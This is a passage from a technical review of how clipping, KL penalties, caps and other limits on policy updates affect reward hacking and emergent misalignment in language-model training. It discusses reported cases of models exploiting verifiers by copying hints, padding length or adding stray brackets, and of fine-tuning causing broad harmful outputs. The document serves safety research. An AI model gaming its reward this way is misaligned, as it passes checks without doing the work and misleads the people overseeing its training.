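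In a second set of experiments, a learned reward model scored the answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Under clipping, answers grew longer as the reward rose, a familiar form of reward hacking. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers, raw win rates were similar, at 18.2% for clipping and 17.1% for the penalty. Corrected for length, the rates were 7.3% for clipping and 11.3% for the penalty. Accuracy on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, fell from 59.6% to 47.0% with clipping but only to 55.6% with the penalty.

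These are the most relevant results for safety, because they show less exploitation of a flawed reward. But the penalty weakens gradients inside the band (by half at a ratio of 1.1), and the experiment kept the clipped method's default settings. A clipped run with a lower learning rate might have exploited the reward just as little. In the mathematics runs on a 3-billion-parameter model, successive policies differed by about the same amount under both methods, so smaller steps do not obviously explain the better stability there.

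### Probability smoothing

In *It's Not You, It's Clipping*, Dwyer, Sobey and Chapman (2026) mix the current policy with the old one before computing the ratio. A fraction $\alpha$ of the mixture comes from the old policy, so the ratio becomes $(1-\alpha) r_t + \alpha$. The mixture's total variation distance from the old policy is $1-\alpha$ times the current policy's, and they describe this as a soft trust region.

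The trust region is hard to find in the gradient, though. The added $\alpha$ is a constant, so it drops out of the gradient, leaving the unclipped gradient multiplied by $1-\alpha$. Dwyer and colleagues prove this, but maintain that the method does more than lower the learning rate because the mixing contracts the policy. However, it contracts only the mixture inside the formula. People go on to use the unmixed model, and nothing pulls that model back, however far it moves.

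The experiments used three small Qwen models, trained on school-level and competition mathematics with three random seeds per method. The comparison included an unclipped method that used each batch only once. A response counted as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it, even if the model's final answer was different.

| Model and benchmark | Clipped | Unclipped, each batch used once | Smoothed |
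|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 49.4% | 54.1% | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MATH | 34.4% | 36.2% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 73.7% | 75.4% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 45.9% | 48.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 70.3% | 78.4% | 79.9% |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B, MATH | 52.3% | 58.3% | 59.6% |

Smoothing beat clipping in every row, by almost ten points in one. But the unclipped method also beat clipping every time, and on the mathematics-specialized model it came within 1.5 points of smoothing, so most of the improvement on that model seems to come from dropping the clip. The unclipped method is also risky. In a single exploratory run with a 7-billion-parameter model, it collapsed to 0%, while smoothing reached 55.8% on MATH and clipping 53.6%.

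### A penalty on the change in probability

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, accept the criticism that ratios exaggerate changes to rare tokens. They start from DPPO, a rule by Qi and colleagues that masks a token according to its change in probability instead of its ratio. They object that DPPO's mask is still hard, because beyond the threshold it discards a token's gradient instead of correcting the token. They multiply the quadratic penalty by the token's old probability, which moves the point of balance to a fixed change in probability, $\delta$. The weight on the gradient is then $1 - |\pi - \pi_{\text{old}}|/\delta$ when the token is moving away from its old probability, and $1 + |\pi - \pi_{\text{old}}|/\delta$ when it is moving back.

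Their six settings covered models from 1.5 to 35 billion parameters, and some used low-precision arithmetic, which makes training less stable. On two years of a competition mathematics exam, the new penalty matched or exceeded the best alternative in all six. Training with no limit did well in three settings, but scores fell in the other three, in one case from 25% to 17%. Zhang and colleagues also found that training without a trust region was stable in only some configurations.

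Yao and colleagues credit the gain to the corrective push beyond the threshold, because a version that applied the penalty only there did about as well. Their settings make this explanation doubtful. They used a $\delta$ of 12.5, but a probability cannot change by more than 1, so by their formula the weight always lies between 0.92 and 1.08. The penalty could weaken a gradient by at most 8% and could never reverse it. They also tried 2.5, which could not reverse a gradient either, and got slightly worse results. Unless their code scales the penalty differently from the formula, something other than a corrective push made their runs stable. The quadratic penalty on the ratio was often unstable when they ran it at 12.5, but this hardly tests the value of 0.2 that *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization* used.

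One ablation by Yao and colleagues counts against the main argument for soft penalties, which is that they let strong signals move the model further. Both quadratic penalties scale with the size of the advantage, so the penalty balances the gain at the same point for strong and weak signals. Without that scaling, a token with twice the advantage would move twice as far before the penalty stopped it. When Yao and colleagues removed the scaling in two settings, accuracy fell and training became unstable. They suggest that advantages for single tokens are noisy, so a large one may reflect luck. The finding applies to movement since the last batch. A penalty on total drift from a reference model might still benefit from letting strong signals go further, but none of the three papers tests that.

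Smoothness alone does not seem to help much. Rane and colleagues tested a rule that gradually reduces the gradient to zero at the limit and keeps it at zero beyond, so nothing pushes an oversized update back. On a model with 1 billion parameters, the rule raised the average reward score from 0.195 to 0.500 with one training method but lowered it from 0.488 to 0.457 with another, and it did not consistently reduce drift.

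### When a penalty and a cap agree

If developers could choose any distribution over outputs, a KL cap and a KL penalty could specify the same policy. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities and KL is convex, so the problem is convex, and every cap that limits the policy has a matching penalty coefficient $\beta$. In the three-word example with a reward of 1 for "maybe", a $\beta$ of 0.2 produces a policy that gives "maybe" a probability of 60% and has a divergence of 2.09 nats. A hard cap of 2.09 nats produces the same policy.

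The penalty matches the cap only for those rewards. If the reward for "maybe" doubles to 2, the cap keeps the probability of "maybe" at 60%, but the penalty lets it rise to 99.6%, at a divergence of 4.56 nats. A developer who fixes $\beta$ therefore needs to know the scale of the reward in advance. Real training also adjusts a network's parameters instead of choosing probabilities freely, so there may be no value of $\beta$ that matches the cap, as in the cosine example.

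An adaptive weight, which adjusts $\beta$ to hold drift near a target, is a compromise between a cap and a fixed-weight penalty. Auditors have a number to check, as they do with a cap, and the weight adjusts when the scale of the reward changes. The penalty still supplies a gradient on both sides of the target.

An adaptive penalty can be slow to correct drift. After the reward doubles, $\beta$ must also double to bring drift back to 2.09 nats. At Ziegler and colleagues' limit of 2% per update, this takes at least 35 updates, and drift may be well above the target during that time. Schulman and colleagues' coarser rule could double $\beta$ in one update, but such large corrections can push drift below the target.

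### When a penalty implies a cap

A fixed penalty does impose a ceiling on drift if the reward has a limited range. Suppose that the trained policy scores no worse than the reference model on the penalized objective. The reference has no divergence from itself, so its score is just its expected reward, and

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r].$$

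Rearranging gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r]}{\beta} \;\le\; \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\beta}.$$

This bound holds even if training doesn't find the best policy, as long as the trained policy scores no worse than the starting policy on the objective being optimized. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) derives a bound of the same form for a method that steers a model while it generates text. That bound is the maximum reward times a sum of inverse penalty weights.

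With rewards of 0 or 1 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the ceiling on drift is 10 nats. It is lower if the reference model already does well. A model that starts with 70% of answers correct can gain at most 0.3 in reward, so it can drift by at most 3 nats. With a $\beta$ of 0.001 the ceiling is 1,000 nats, which is no restriction in practice. For comparison, a model that passes a test 1% of the time could learn to pass every time while drifting only 4.6 nats, by producing only its passing answers in their original proportions.

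Even a ceiling of 10 nats would allow rare harms to become common, and the actual ceiling can be higher because many training programs divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores in its group. If one answer in eight is correct, this triples the reward differences and raises the ceiling for that question from 10 nats to about 30.

If the reward has no upper limit, a KL penalty puts no ceiling on how far an update can move the model. With any fixed penalty weight, a large enough reward for one output can outweigh the penalty and move nearly all the probability to that output. Learned reward models often produce scores with no fixed range, although a developer can limit the range, for example by passing the scores through a sigmoid function. The Llama experiments in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization* used a learned reward model and a KL weight of 0.0001 or zero, so the KL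 penalty gave no useful ceiling.

### Prices and quantities

Economists have long debated the same choice in pollution control, where a regulator can tax emissions or limit them. Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that, under the usual convexity assumptions, the two methods give identical results if the regulator knows all the costs and benefits. They differ when the regulator must set the tax or the limit before learning how much firms will pay to cut pollution. The amount of pollution under a tax then depends on that unknown cost, while a limit makes the amount certain but may turn out to be too strict or too lax.

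Under Weitzman's criterion, a limit on pollution does better than a tax if the marginal harm of pollution rises more steeply than the marginal cost of cutting it, and worse if it rises less steeply. He restated the rule in these terms in *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions* (2019). His example of a steep rise occurs at the level of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming.

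Applied to training, this is only an analogy, with drift in place of pollution and the benefits of drift in place of the firm's savings. Suppose a developer expects the next unit of drift to bring a benefit of $10 - d$ and cause harm of $4d$, where $d$ is the drift so far. These are equal at 2 units, so the developer can either cap drift at 2 or set a penalty of 8 per unit. If the benefit turns out to be $12 - d$, the ideal drift is 2.4 units, but the penalty leads to 4. Compared with the ideal, the penalty loses 6.4 units of net benefit and the cap loses 0.4. If the marginal harm instead rises slowly, at $d/4$, the developer would set a cap of 8 or a penalty of 2. The same change in benefit then loses 0.1 with the penalty and 1.6 with the cap.

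Weitzman also shows that taxes gain an advantage over limits when there are many independent polluters, because a single tax leads those who can cut pollution more cheaply to cut more. Similarly, a single $\beta$ allows more drift on prompts where drift increases the reward more, while a separate cap for each prompt does not. Another of his results favours caps, because it shows that a limit becomes more attractive if cutting pollution tends to be unusually expensive when pollution is unusually harmful. Reward hacking fits this description well. An exploitable error in the proxy makes drift increase the proxy reward unusually fast, so a soft penalty allows more drift when drift does the most damage.

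Weitzman adds that the choice between setting a price and setting a quantity matters little if the regulator can adjust the instrument continually and firms respond at once. An adaptive $\beta$ approximates this, with some delay. The analogy is weakest where $\beta$ adjusts to measured drift rather than measured harm. The regulator in Weitzman's example controls the pollutant itself, whereas the same amount of drift could result from a friendlier tone or from a rare dangerous output becoming common.

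## The case that the size of a change is the wrong thing to limit

Some researchers would rather control the direction of a change than its size, because the same amount of drift can be harmless or dangerous. They argue that a limit on size slows good and bad learning alike.

### How hacks crowd out correct answers

Moya and colleagues divide a model's answers into three groups: correct answers, hacks (wrong answers that the checking program, or verifier, accepts) and rejected answers. They assume the verifier never rejects a correct answer. If $p_G$ and $p_H$ are the probabilities of correct answers and hacks, the expected reward is their sum, $p$, and the hacked share of accepted answers is $q = p_H/p$. Correct answers and hacks earn the same reward, so the objective favours neither.

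The hacked share can still grow, because the same parameters control all three groups. For each group, let $s$ be the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, which is the direction in parameter space that raises the group's probability fastest. With $N$ for rejected answers, and with exact gradients and very small steps, the hacked share grows exactly when

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

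The second term is never negative. Hacks contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share, so the more common they are, the more strongly training reinforces them. The first term is positive when the direction that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. For example, studying the visible tests may help a model write correct programs, but help it even more to write programs that pass only those tests. The first term can also be negative, and if it outweighs the second, the hacked share shrinks.

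In the simplest case, the model has one answer of each kind and a separate adjustable score for each. The logarithm of $p_H/p_G$ then changes at a rate of $(1-p)(p_H - p_G)$, so whichever accepted answer starts more common increases its lead over the other. A larger simulation started with two thirds of answers accepted. When hacks were 10% of the accepted answers at the start, correctness rose throughout. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start, although the reward rose in all three cases.

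The condition does not depend on the length of a training step. In the same kind of simulation, Moya and colleagues varied the step size from 0.025 to 0.4. After adjusting for the greater distance that larger steps cover, they found that the results differed from those of infinitely small steps by about 0.01. A limit that only shortens every step therefore delays the spread of hacks but does not prevent it.

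### Why more data from the verifier does not help

Suppose the verifier accepts two answers, A and B. In one possible world A is correct and B is a hack, and in another B is correct and A is a hack. The verifier returns the same verdicts in both worlds, so the training program samples the same answers, computes the same gradients and produces the same model. Any safeguard that uses only the record of this training run must therefore make the same correction in both worlds. If the correction makes B less likely, it suppresses a hack in the first world and a correct answer in the second.

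This is the idea behind the proof that no such safeguard can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. The proof assumes only that the model starts with some chance of producing each kind of answer. Collecting more verdicts does not help, because the two records stay identical however long they get.

The theorem rules out a demanding guarantee, one that would hold for every way of dividing the accepted answers into right and wrong. Developers usually know something about which accepted answers are wrong. Anyone who finds the expected test outputs written into a program, for example, knows that it is a hack. Moya and colleagues accept that such knowledge can take a case outside their theorem, but a clip, cap or KL penalty does not use it.

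### What a KL penalty does and does not bound

A KL penalty still gives a guarantee about hacks. If training starts at the reference model and never lowers the penalized objective, bounded rewards put a ceiling on total drift. By Pinsker's inequality, a drift of $K$ nats can change the probability of hacks by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$.

But the developer has to give up nearly all the learning to get the guarantee. $K$ must be at most 0.02 nats to ensure that hacks rise by no more than 10 percentage points. For a model that starts with 70% of its answers accepted, this requires a penalty weight $\beta$ of 15, and the best policy at that weight raises the acceptance rate only to about 71.4%. With a more usual $\beta$ of 0.1, the ceiling is 3 nats and the bound exceeds 100%.

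The penalty also doesn't control which way the probability moves. Moya and colleagues illustrate this with a related penalty that holds the relative probability of two accepted answers at its reference value. If the reference gives the correct answer 70% and training has raised it to 90%, this penalty pulls the model back towards its earlier errors.

### Auditing some of the answers

Their own remedy is to add information. An audit reveals whether an accepted answer is really correct, and the training program uses the audited hacks to estimate $h$, the gradient of the hack probability. Subtracting $h$ from the update would make hacks less likely, but it might also slow the growth of the reward $g$ is pursuing, where $g$ is the reward gradient. So the program first removes the part of $h$ that lies along $g$:

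$$u = -\lambda\left(h - \frac{g\cdot h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right).$$

To a first approximation, this correction leaves the acceptance rate alone, so any hacks it removes become correct answers.

They tested it on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to a table of rules, and the verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt also contained a hint that was wrong except for the last pair, so the model could earn the full reward by copying it. The model first learned from a mixture of correct, hint-copying and rejected answers, then went through 20 rounds of reinforcement learning. The results in the table are averages over five runs.

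| Training | Accepted | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Verifier's reward only | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| All accepted answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| A quarter of accepted answers audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| All audited, subtracting $h$ directly | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |

In the audited runs, the correction was always at least as long as the ordinary step it modified, so smaller updates do not explain their success. Removing the part along $g$ sped up the early rounds but made little difference by the end. Most of the benefit seems to come from the labels, which were perfect and covered an easy task. Every accepted answer also had a chance of being audited. In a simulation where the audits covered only a small fixed set of answers, hacks remained common.

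None of these runs used a KL penalty, so they do not show how much one would have helped. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies the probabilities of all accepted answers to a prompt by the same factor. This preserves the original split between correct answers and hacks, so a penalty can stop training from making the split worse but cannot improve it. If the prompts were all alike, keeping that split would leave about 44% of answers correct, far above 2.2% and far below 97.2%.

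### Emergent misalignment

In the digit task, training damaged the skill it was supposed to improve. Damage can also appear in behaviour far removed from the training task. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case, in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a small specialized dataset) to answer ordinary programming requests with code that contained hidden security flaws. The model then suggested self-harm in reply to everyday questions and expressed racist and sexist views. This spread from a narrow task to broad bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment. Even training on unpopular aesthetic preferences can cause it.

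*Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) reports the finding most directly relevant to size limits. According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary, a model can become broadly misaligned with a smaller change to its parameters than it needs to become misaligned on the training task alone, and the broadly misaligned solution is also more stable.

Suppose that a broad change to a model's parameters, with length 1, fits the training data as well as a narrow change with length 2. A cap of 1.5 on length would permit the broad change and exclude the narrow one. A soft penalty on length, whatever its weight, would also favour the broad change. Either limit would push the model towards the more dangerous result. This holds only for limits on parameters, because the broad change alters answers to many more kinds of question. A limit on the change in outputs, measured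 over a wide range of prompts, could favour the narrow change instead.

Changing the pace of training does not seem to lead to the narrow solution either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset. They found no strong runs that fitted the data equally well and stayed better aligned on other questions.

Other experiments suggest that safety training can fail after quite restricted changes to a model's weights. Kaczér and colleagues cite studies that induced emergent misalignment in models as small as half a billion parameters with rank-one updates to only a few layers. A rank-one update adds the product of two vectors to a weight matrix, so changing a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights takes 2,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million. Such an update can still move the weights far, so these results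 are stronger evidence against limiting the number of adjustable parameters than against limiting distance. The digit task is better evidence about distance. Its 20 updates had a learning rate of 0.00001, and its optimizer typically moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate at each step. Each trained parameter therefore probably moved by about 0.0002 at most while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. However, that model had already learned to copy hints, so it needed little further change.

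### Five defences compared

Kaczér and colleagues tested five ways to prevent emergent misalignment during fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on four datasets of subtly harmful answers, covering code, law, medicine and security, with about 5,400 training examples each. A judge model scored each model's answers to 24 general questions. They also measured how well each model had learned the harmful task, because a defence that blocks all learning would look safe but be useless for fine-tuning.

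Two of the defences limit the size of a change. One penalizes KL divergence from the original model on the fine-tuning data, and the other penalizes the squared distance between the internal activations of the original and fine-tuned models.

The other three defences rely on some idea of what bad behaviour looks like. One adds a "persona vector" to the model's activations during training. The vector is the difference between the activations when the model is told to be evil and when it is told to be helpful, and adding it lets the weights fit the data without moving in that direction. Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant. The last defence mixes harmless examples into the training data. Its best version selects examples to which an aligned model assigns much higher probability than several deliberately misaligned models do, and leaves out refusals.

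The table averages the results for the smaller model over the four datasets.

| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers on the trained task | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty, weight 0.1 | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Activation distance penalty | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
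| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| Selected harmless data, 5% | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

The KL penalty cut broad misalignment by 92%, but it also nearly halved learning of the trained task. On the code data, a weaker penalty, with a weight of 0.03, cut broad misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5% and left the trained behaviour almost unchanged. On the legal data, the same weight reduced broad misalignment only from 25% to 18%, and the weight that brought it down to 3% also cut the trained behaviour from 23% to 9%.

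The activation penalty had almost no effect on anything at any of the five weights tested. It was probably too weak to restrict the model, so its failure is weak evidence about whether activation distance matters.

On the larger model, the KL penalty reduced broad misalignment from 30.3% to 2.8%. The selected data reduced it to 4.5% when it made up 5% of the mixture and to 0.3% when it made up 50%. In either amount, the selected data preserved much more of the trained behaviour than the penalty did. Except for one set of reinforcement learning experiments, the main results come from single runs, so small differences between methods mean little.

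The strongest evidence against the KL penalty is that it stopped the 7-billion-parameter model from learning a harmless task. Kaczér and colleagues trained the model on arithmetic in which the symbols had swapped meanings, so that "+" might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from about zero to between 30% and 38% on the three versions of this task. With the penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%. The penalty did no harm on arithmetic with the usual meanings.

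The penalty appears to have blocked a useful change only because it was large, as the critics predict, but the failure is more complete than expected from the penalty formula. If the original model gives the right token a probability of 1 in 1,000, a penalty weight of 0.1 should still let that probability rise above 90%, whichever direction of the KL divergence is used. The code may scale the penalty differently, or training may have been too short. The paper reports only one penalty weight for this task.

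In a more realistic test, however, the KL penalty did not hinder learning. Before fine-tuning, the model answered no questions correctly on a test in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its score to 41.6%, and fine-tuning with the penalty raised it to 44.6%. The penalty may therefore be a serious obstacle only when a task contradicts something the model already does confidently.

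The persona vector did badly in reinforcement learning, which shows that a defence can still do harm when we know roughly which direction is bad. Without any defence, training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score on school-level word problems from 66% to 91%. With a KL penalty of 0.1, the score rose to 88%, but with a persona vector at the strength used in the main comparison, it fell to 38%.

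### Steering towards flat regions

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose a direction without labelling any behaviour as bad. They suspect that reward hacking often exploits narrow peaks in the proxy reward, where a slight change to the model would lose most of the gain. So they let the model move as far as it likes but steer it towards flat regions, where nearby versions of the model earn similar rewards. If $J$ is the average proxy reward, the new objective is

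$$J(\theta) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_\theta J(\theta)\rVert^2.$$

The second term penalizes the length of the gradient. This changes the direction of each update, moving the model towards places where the gradient is short, whereas limiting update size by shrinking a long gradient only shortens the step. Computing the penalty requires a second gradient from a slightly shifted copy of the model. In one experiment this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the answers.

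The theory connects flatness to accuracy in three steps. Penalizing the gradient leads to flat peaks. At a flat peak, two similar answers are unlikely to receive very different proxy rewards. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar answers, any similar pair with very different proxy rewards must include an error, so fewer such pairs mean a more accurate proxy. The proof assumes continuous actions with random noise of a fixed shape, which does not describe a language model choosing tokens. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the assumption of gradual change in the true reward is doubtful in mathematics, where changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.

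The experiments are more persuasive than the theory. In the first three rows below, a learned reward model scored open-ended answers, and the figure is how often a judge preferred them to reference answers. The other rows give accuracy on school-level word problems, where either a fixed rule or a small language model judged correctness during training.

| Task and model size | No limit | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
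|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended answers, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Open-ended answers, 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Open-ended answers, 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Word problems, fixed rule, 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Word problems, fixed rule, 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Word problems, model as judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
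| Word problems, model as judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty in every comparison, and for the open-ended answers the researchers searched for the best strength of each method. The largest gains came where the proxy was easiest to exploit. With no limit, the smallest model learned to raise its judge's score by adding surplus brackets and invented HTML tags, and the gradient norm increased as this began. With the fixed rule, the KL penalty did worse than no limit, which supports the objection that it holds back useful learning.

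They also tried replacing the reference model with the current model at regular intervals, which keeps the KL penalty but removes its limit on total drift. On a summarization task, this raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model from 62% to 78%, and no fixed penalty weight they tried did as well. After each reset, the gradient norm rose until the reward levelled off, then fell along with the reward model's error. This fits their explanation, although the resets did not help on one of the four models.

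As its authors point out, the method can fail where a proxy is flat but wrong. Gradient regularization could encourage hacking there, and the small gradient would be falsely reassuring. In an extreme case described by Moya and colleagues, a verifier accepts everything, so the gradient is zero everywhere and the method corrects nothing, however many answers are wrong. In their simulations, where hacks earned the same reward as correct answers, hacks became more common under gradient regularization but rarer with audits. Flatness is probably a good guide to whether the proxy is right when a hack depends on a fragile trick, such as a stray bracket, but not when the hack works as reliably as copying a hint.

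### When nobody knows which direction is bad

Supporters of size limits can reply that each of these remedies depends on a condition that may not hold. Audits require someone who can recognize a hack, persona vectors and selected data require examples of the bad behaviour, and gradient regularization requires errors in the proxy to be sharp. A developer who doesn't know what kind of harm to expect can still limit how far the model moves.

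Moya and colleagues' theorem rules out only a guarantee with no loss of correct answers, so it fits this reply better than it may seem to. A developer who accepts losing some correct answers can still use a ratio cap to keep the rate of hacks within a fixed multiple of the reference model's.

There is also evidence that one model's bad direction can be a poor guide to another's. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned models on different harmful datasets and extracted the direction in which each model's activations had shifted when it gave misaligned answers. For one 32-billion-parameter model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), while those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code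 direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned, whereas removing the medical direction made it less so.

Li and colleagues also found that the damage was easier to predict than its direction. Before fine-tuning, they used the original model's activations to measure how close each of 822 prompts was to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts further from the training data tended to produce less harmful answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. This may help explain why a KL penalty measured only on the fine-tuning data worked so well for Kaczér and colleagues, since it restricts the model's behaviour close to where the damage is worst.

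Defences that depend on data can also succeed for superficial reasons. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few aligned examples at first seemed to cure misaligned models almost immediately, but most of this effect came from a difference in response length. After the experimenters equalized the lengths, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. A developer who mixes in harmless examples would need to rule out this kind of effect before concluding that the model had learned the right lesson.

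The reply is weaker if the limit is later removed. According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary, Soligo and colleagues found that a KL penalty suppresses emergent misalignment, but a small amount of further training without the penalty lets the misalignment spread again. A company that sells fine-tuning can apply the penalty to every job it runs, but not to training done by someone who has a copy of the weights.

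## Whether ratio clipping keeps a policy within its limit

The arguments for and against size limits depend on the limit holding. PPO's clip, the best-known limit in language-model training, does not prevent the probability ratio from going well beyond the stated band. Researchers have known this since at least 2019, and several newer methods try to fix it.

### The theory behind trust regions

The answers in a batch come from the old policy, so the training program can only estimate how well a new policy would score. The estimated change in expected reward is

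$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[R(y) \sum_t (r_t - 1)\right],$$

where $R(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ and $r_t$ is the probability ratio of its $t$-th token. The estimate is accurate for tiny changes and gets worse as the policy moves. Qi and colleagues, adapting a 2015 result to language models, prove a limit on how much worse. Suppose that answers have at most $T$ tokens, that rewards lie between $-\xi$ and $\xi$, and that $D$ is the largest total variation between the two policies' next-token probabilities in any context. Then the true change in expected reward, $J$, satisfies

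$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) \;\ge\; L(\pi) - 2\xi\,T(T-1)\,D^2.$$

If $L$ is larger than the amount subtracted, the update is certain to raise the expected reward.

This condition is very hard to meet. The average distance of the ratio from 1 is twice the total variation, so $L$ is at most $2\xi TD$. $L$ can therefore exceed the amount subtracted only if $D$ is below $1/(T-1)$, which is about 0.001 for answers of 1,000 tokens. Qi and colleagues train with total variation thresholds of 0.15 to 0.2 and allow answers of 8,000 tokens or more. They also prove a second bound for long answers, based on $\bar D$, the expected total variation summed over an answer. This bound subtracts $4\xi\bar D$, but $L$ is at most $2\xi\bar D$, so it can never guarantee an improvement. The theory gives a reason to prefer small updates, but it does not show that the limits people use are small enough. Even a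 perfect trust region would guarantee improvement only on the proxy reward used in training.

Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), the 2015 algorithm that came with the original result, does set a hard cap. In the form that Schulman and colleagues give, each update solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r_t A_t] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\Vert\, \pi)\big] \le \delta.$$

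The theory behind TRPO suggests a penalty, but the algorithm uses a constraint because it is hard to find one penalty weight that works across different problems, or even throughout a single training run.

The theory behind TRPO limits the change in every context, but TRPO itself limits only the average over sampled contexts. With an average limit of 0.01 nats, one context in a thousand could change by 10 nats if the others stayed the same. TRPO also solves the optimization problem only approximately, treating the objective as linear and the divergence as quadratic. Even so, the calculations take a lot of computation for large networks, so PPO replaced the constraint with a clip.

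### PPO's clip, case by case

For each sampled token, PPO maximizes

$$\min\big(r_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big),$$

usually with $\epsilon$ at 0.2. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the version most common in training language models to reason, keeps this formula, computes advantages from groups of answers as DeepSeek does, and divides them by the group's standard deviation.

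When the clipped term is smaller than the unclipped term, the objective is constant and the token contributes no gradient. Whether it is smaller depends on the sign of the advantage and the value of the ratio.

| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Raises the token's probability | Raises the token's probability | No gradient |
| Negative | No gradient | Lowers the token's probability | Lowers the token's probability |

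The gradient disappears only when the token has moved out of the band in the direction its advantage favours. If the token has moved out on the other side, the gradient remains and pushes it back. For instance, if "maybe" in the three-word example has a ratio of 5 and a negative advantage, its gradient has the full weight of 5. The minimum in the formula preserves these corrective gradients. When Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried clipping without the minimum in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, it performed extremely badly.

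### How the ratio leaves the band

Clipping does not stop a ratio from passing 1.2, because it takes effect only after a token's ratio has crossed the limit. At the first update on each batch, every ratio is exactly 1, so the clip has no effect and the learning rate largely determines how far the policy moves. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, a 2024 paper, notes that a step can go arbitrarily far past the limit and that the policy may not come back.

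Updates for other tokens can also push a clipped token's ratio further outside the clipping range. Wang and colleagues prove that this happens, for a small enough step, whenever the gradient of the whole batch points partly in the direction of the clipped token's own gradient. Similar samples make this likely, as does momentum, which carries earlier gradients into later steps. Across more than a million samples, the condition held 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task. The largest ratios exceeded 4 on almost all their tasks, although the clip was set at 1.2.

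The clip also applies only to tokens that the old policy sampled. Suppose the sampled word is "yes" and its probability stays at 0.90, while "no" falls from 0.09 to 0 and "maybe" rises from 0.01 to 0.10. The sampled ratio is 1, but "maybe" is now ten times as likely. The KL divergence in TRPO's direction is infinite, because the new policy never produces a word that the old one sometimes did. Wang and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever there are at least three possible outputs.

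These early findings come mostly from small networks that control simulated robots. In the same setting, *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021) reports that with a low learning rate, PPO without the clip still kept the average KL between successive policies small on all eight tasks. So when a clipped run stays close to its old policy, the clip may not be the reason.

Many current training programs add a separate check, described in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026). The program measures KL as it goes through a batch and stops reusing the batch once KL exceeds a limit. This is closer to a hard cap, but it takes effect only after an update has exceeded the limit, and it does not undo that update.

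The probability ratio tracks harm well, but PPO's clipping does not keep it between 0.8 and 1.2. If it did, the protection would be strong, because no update could make any token more than 1.2 times as likely in any context. That would be a per-update version of the bound on harm that makes quantilizers attractive.

### Rare tokens and common tokens

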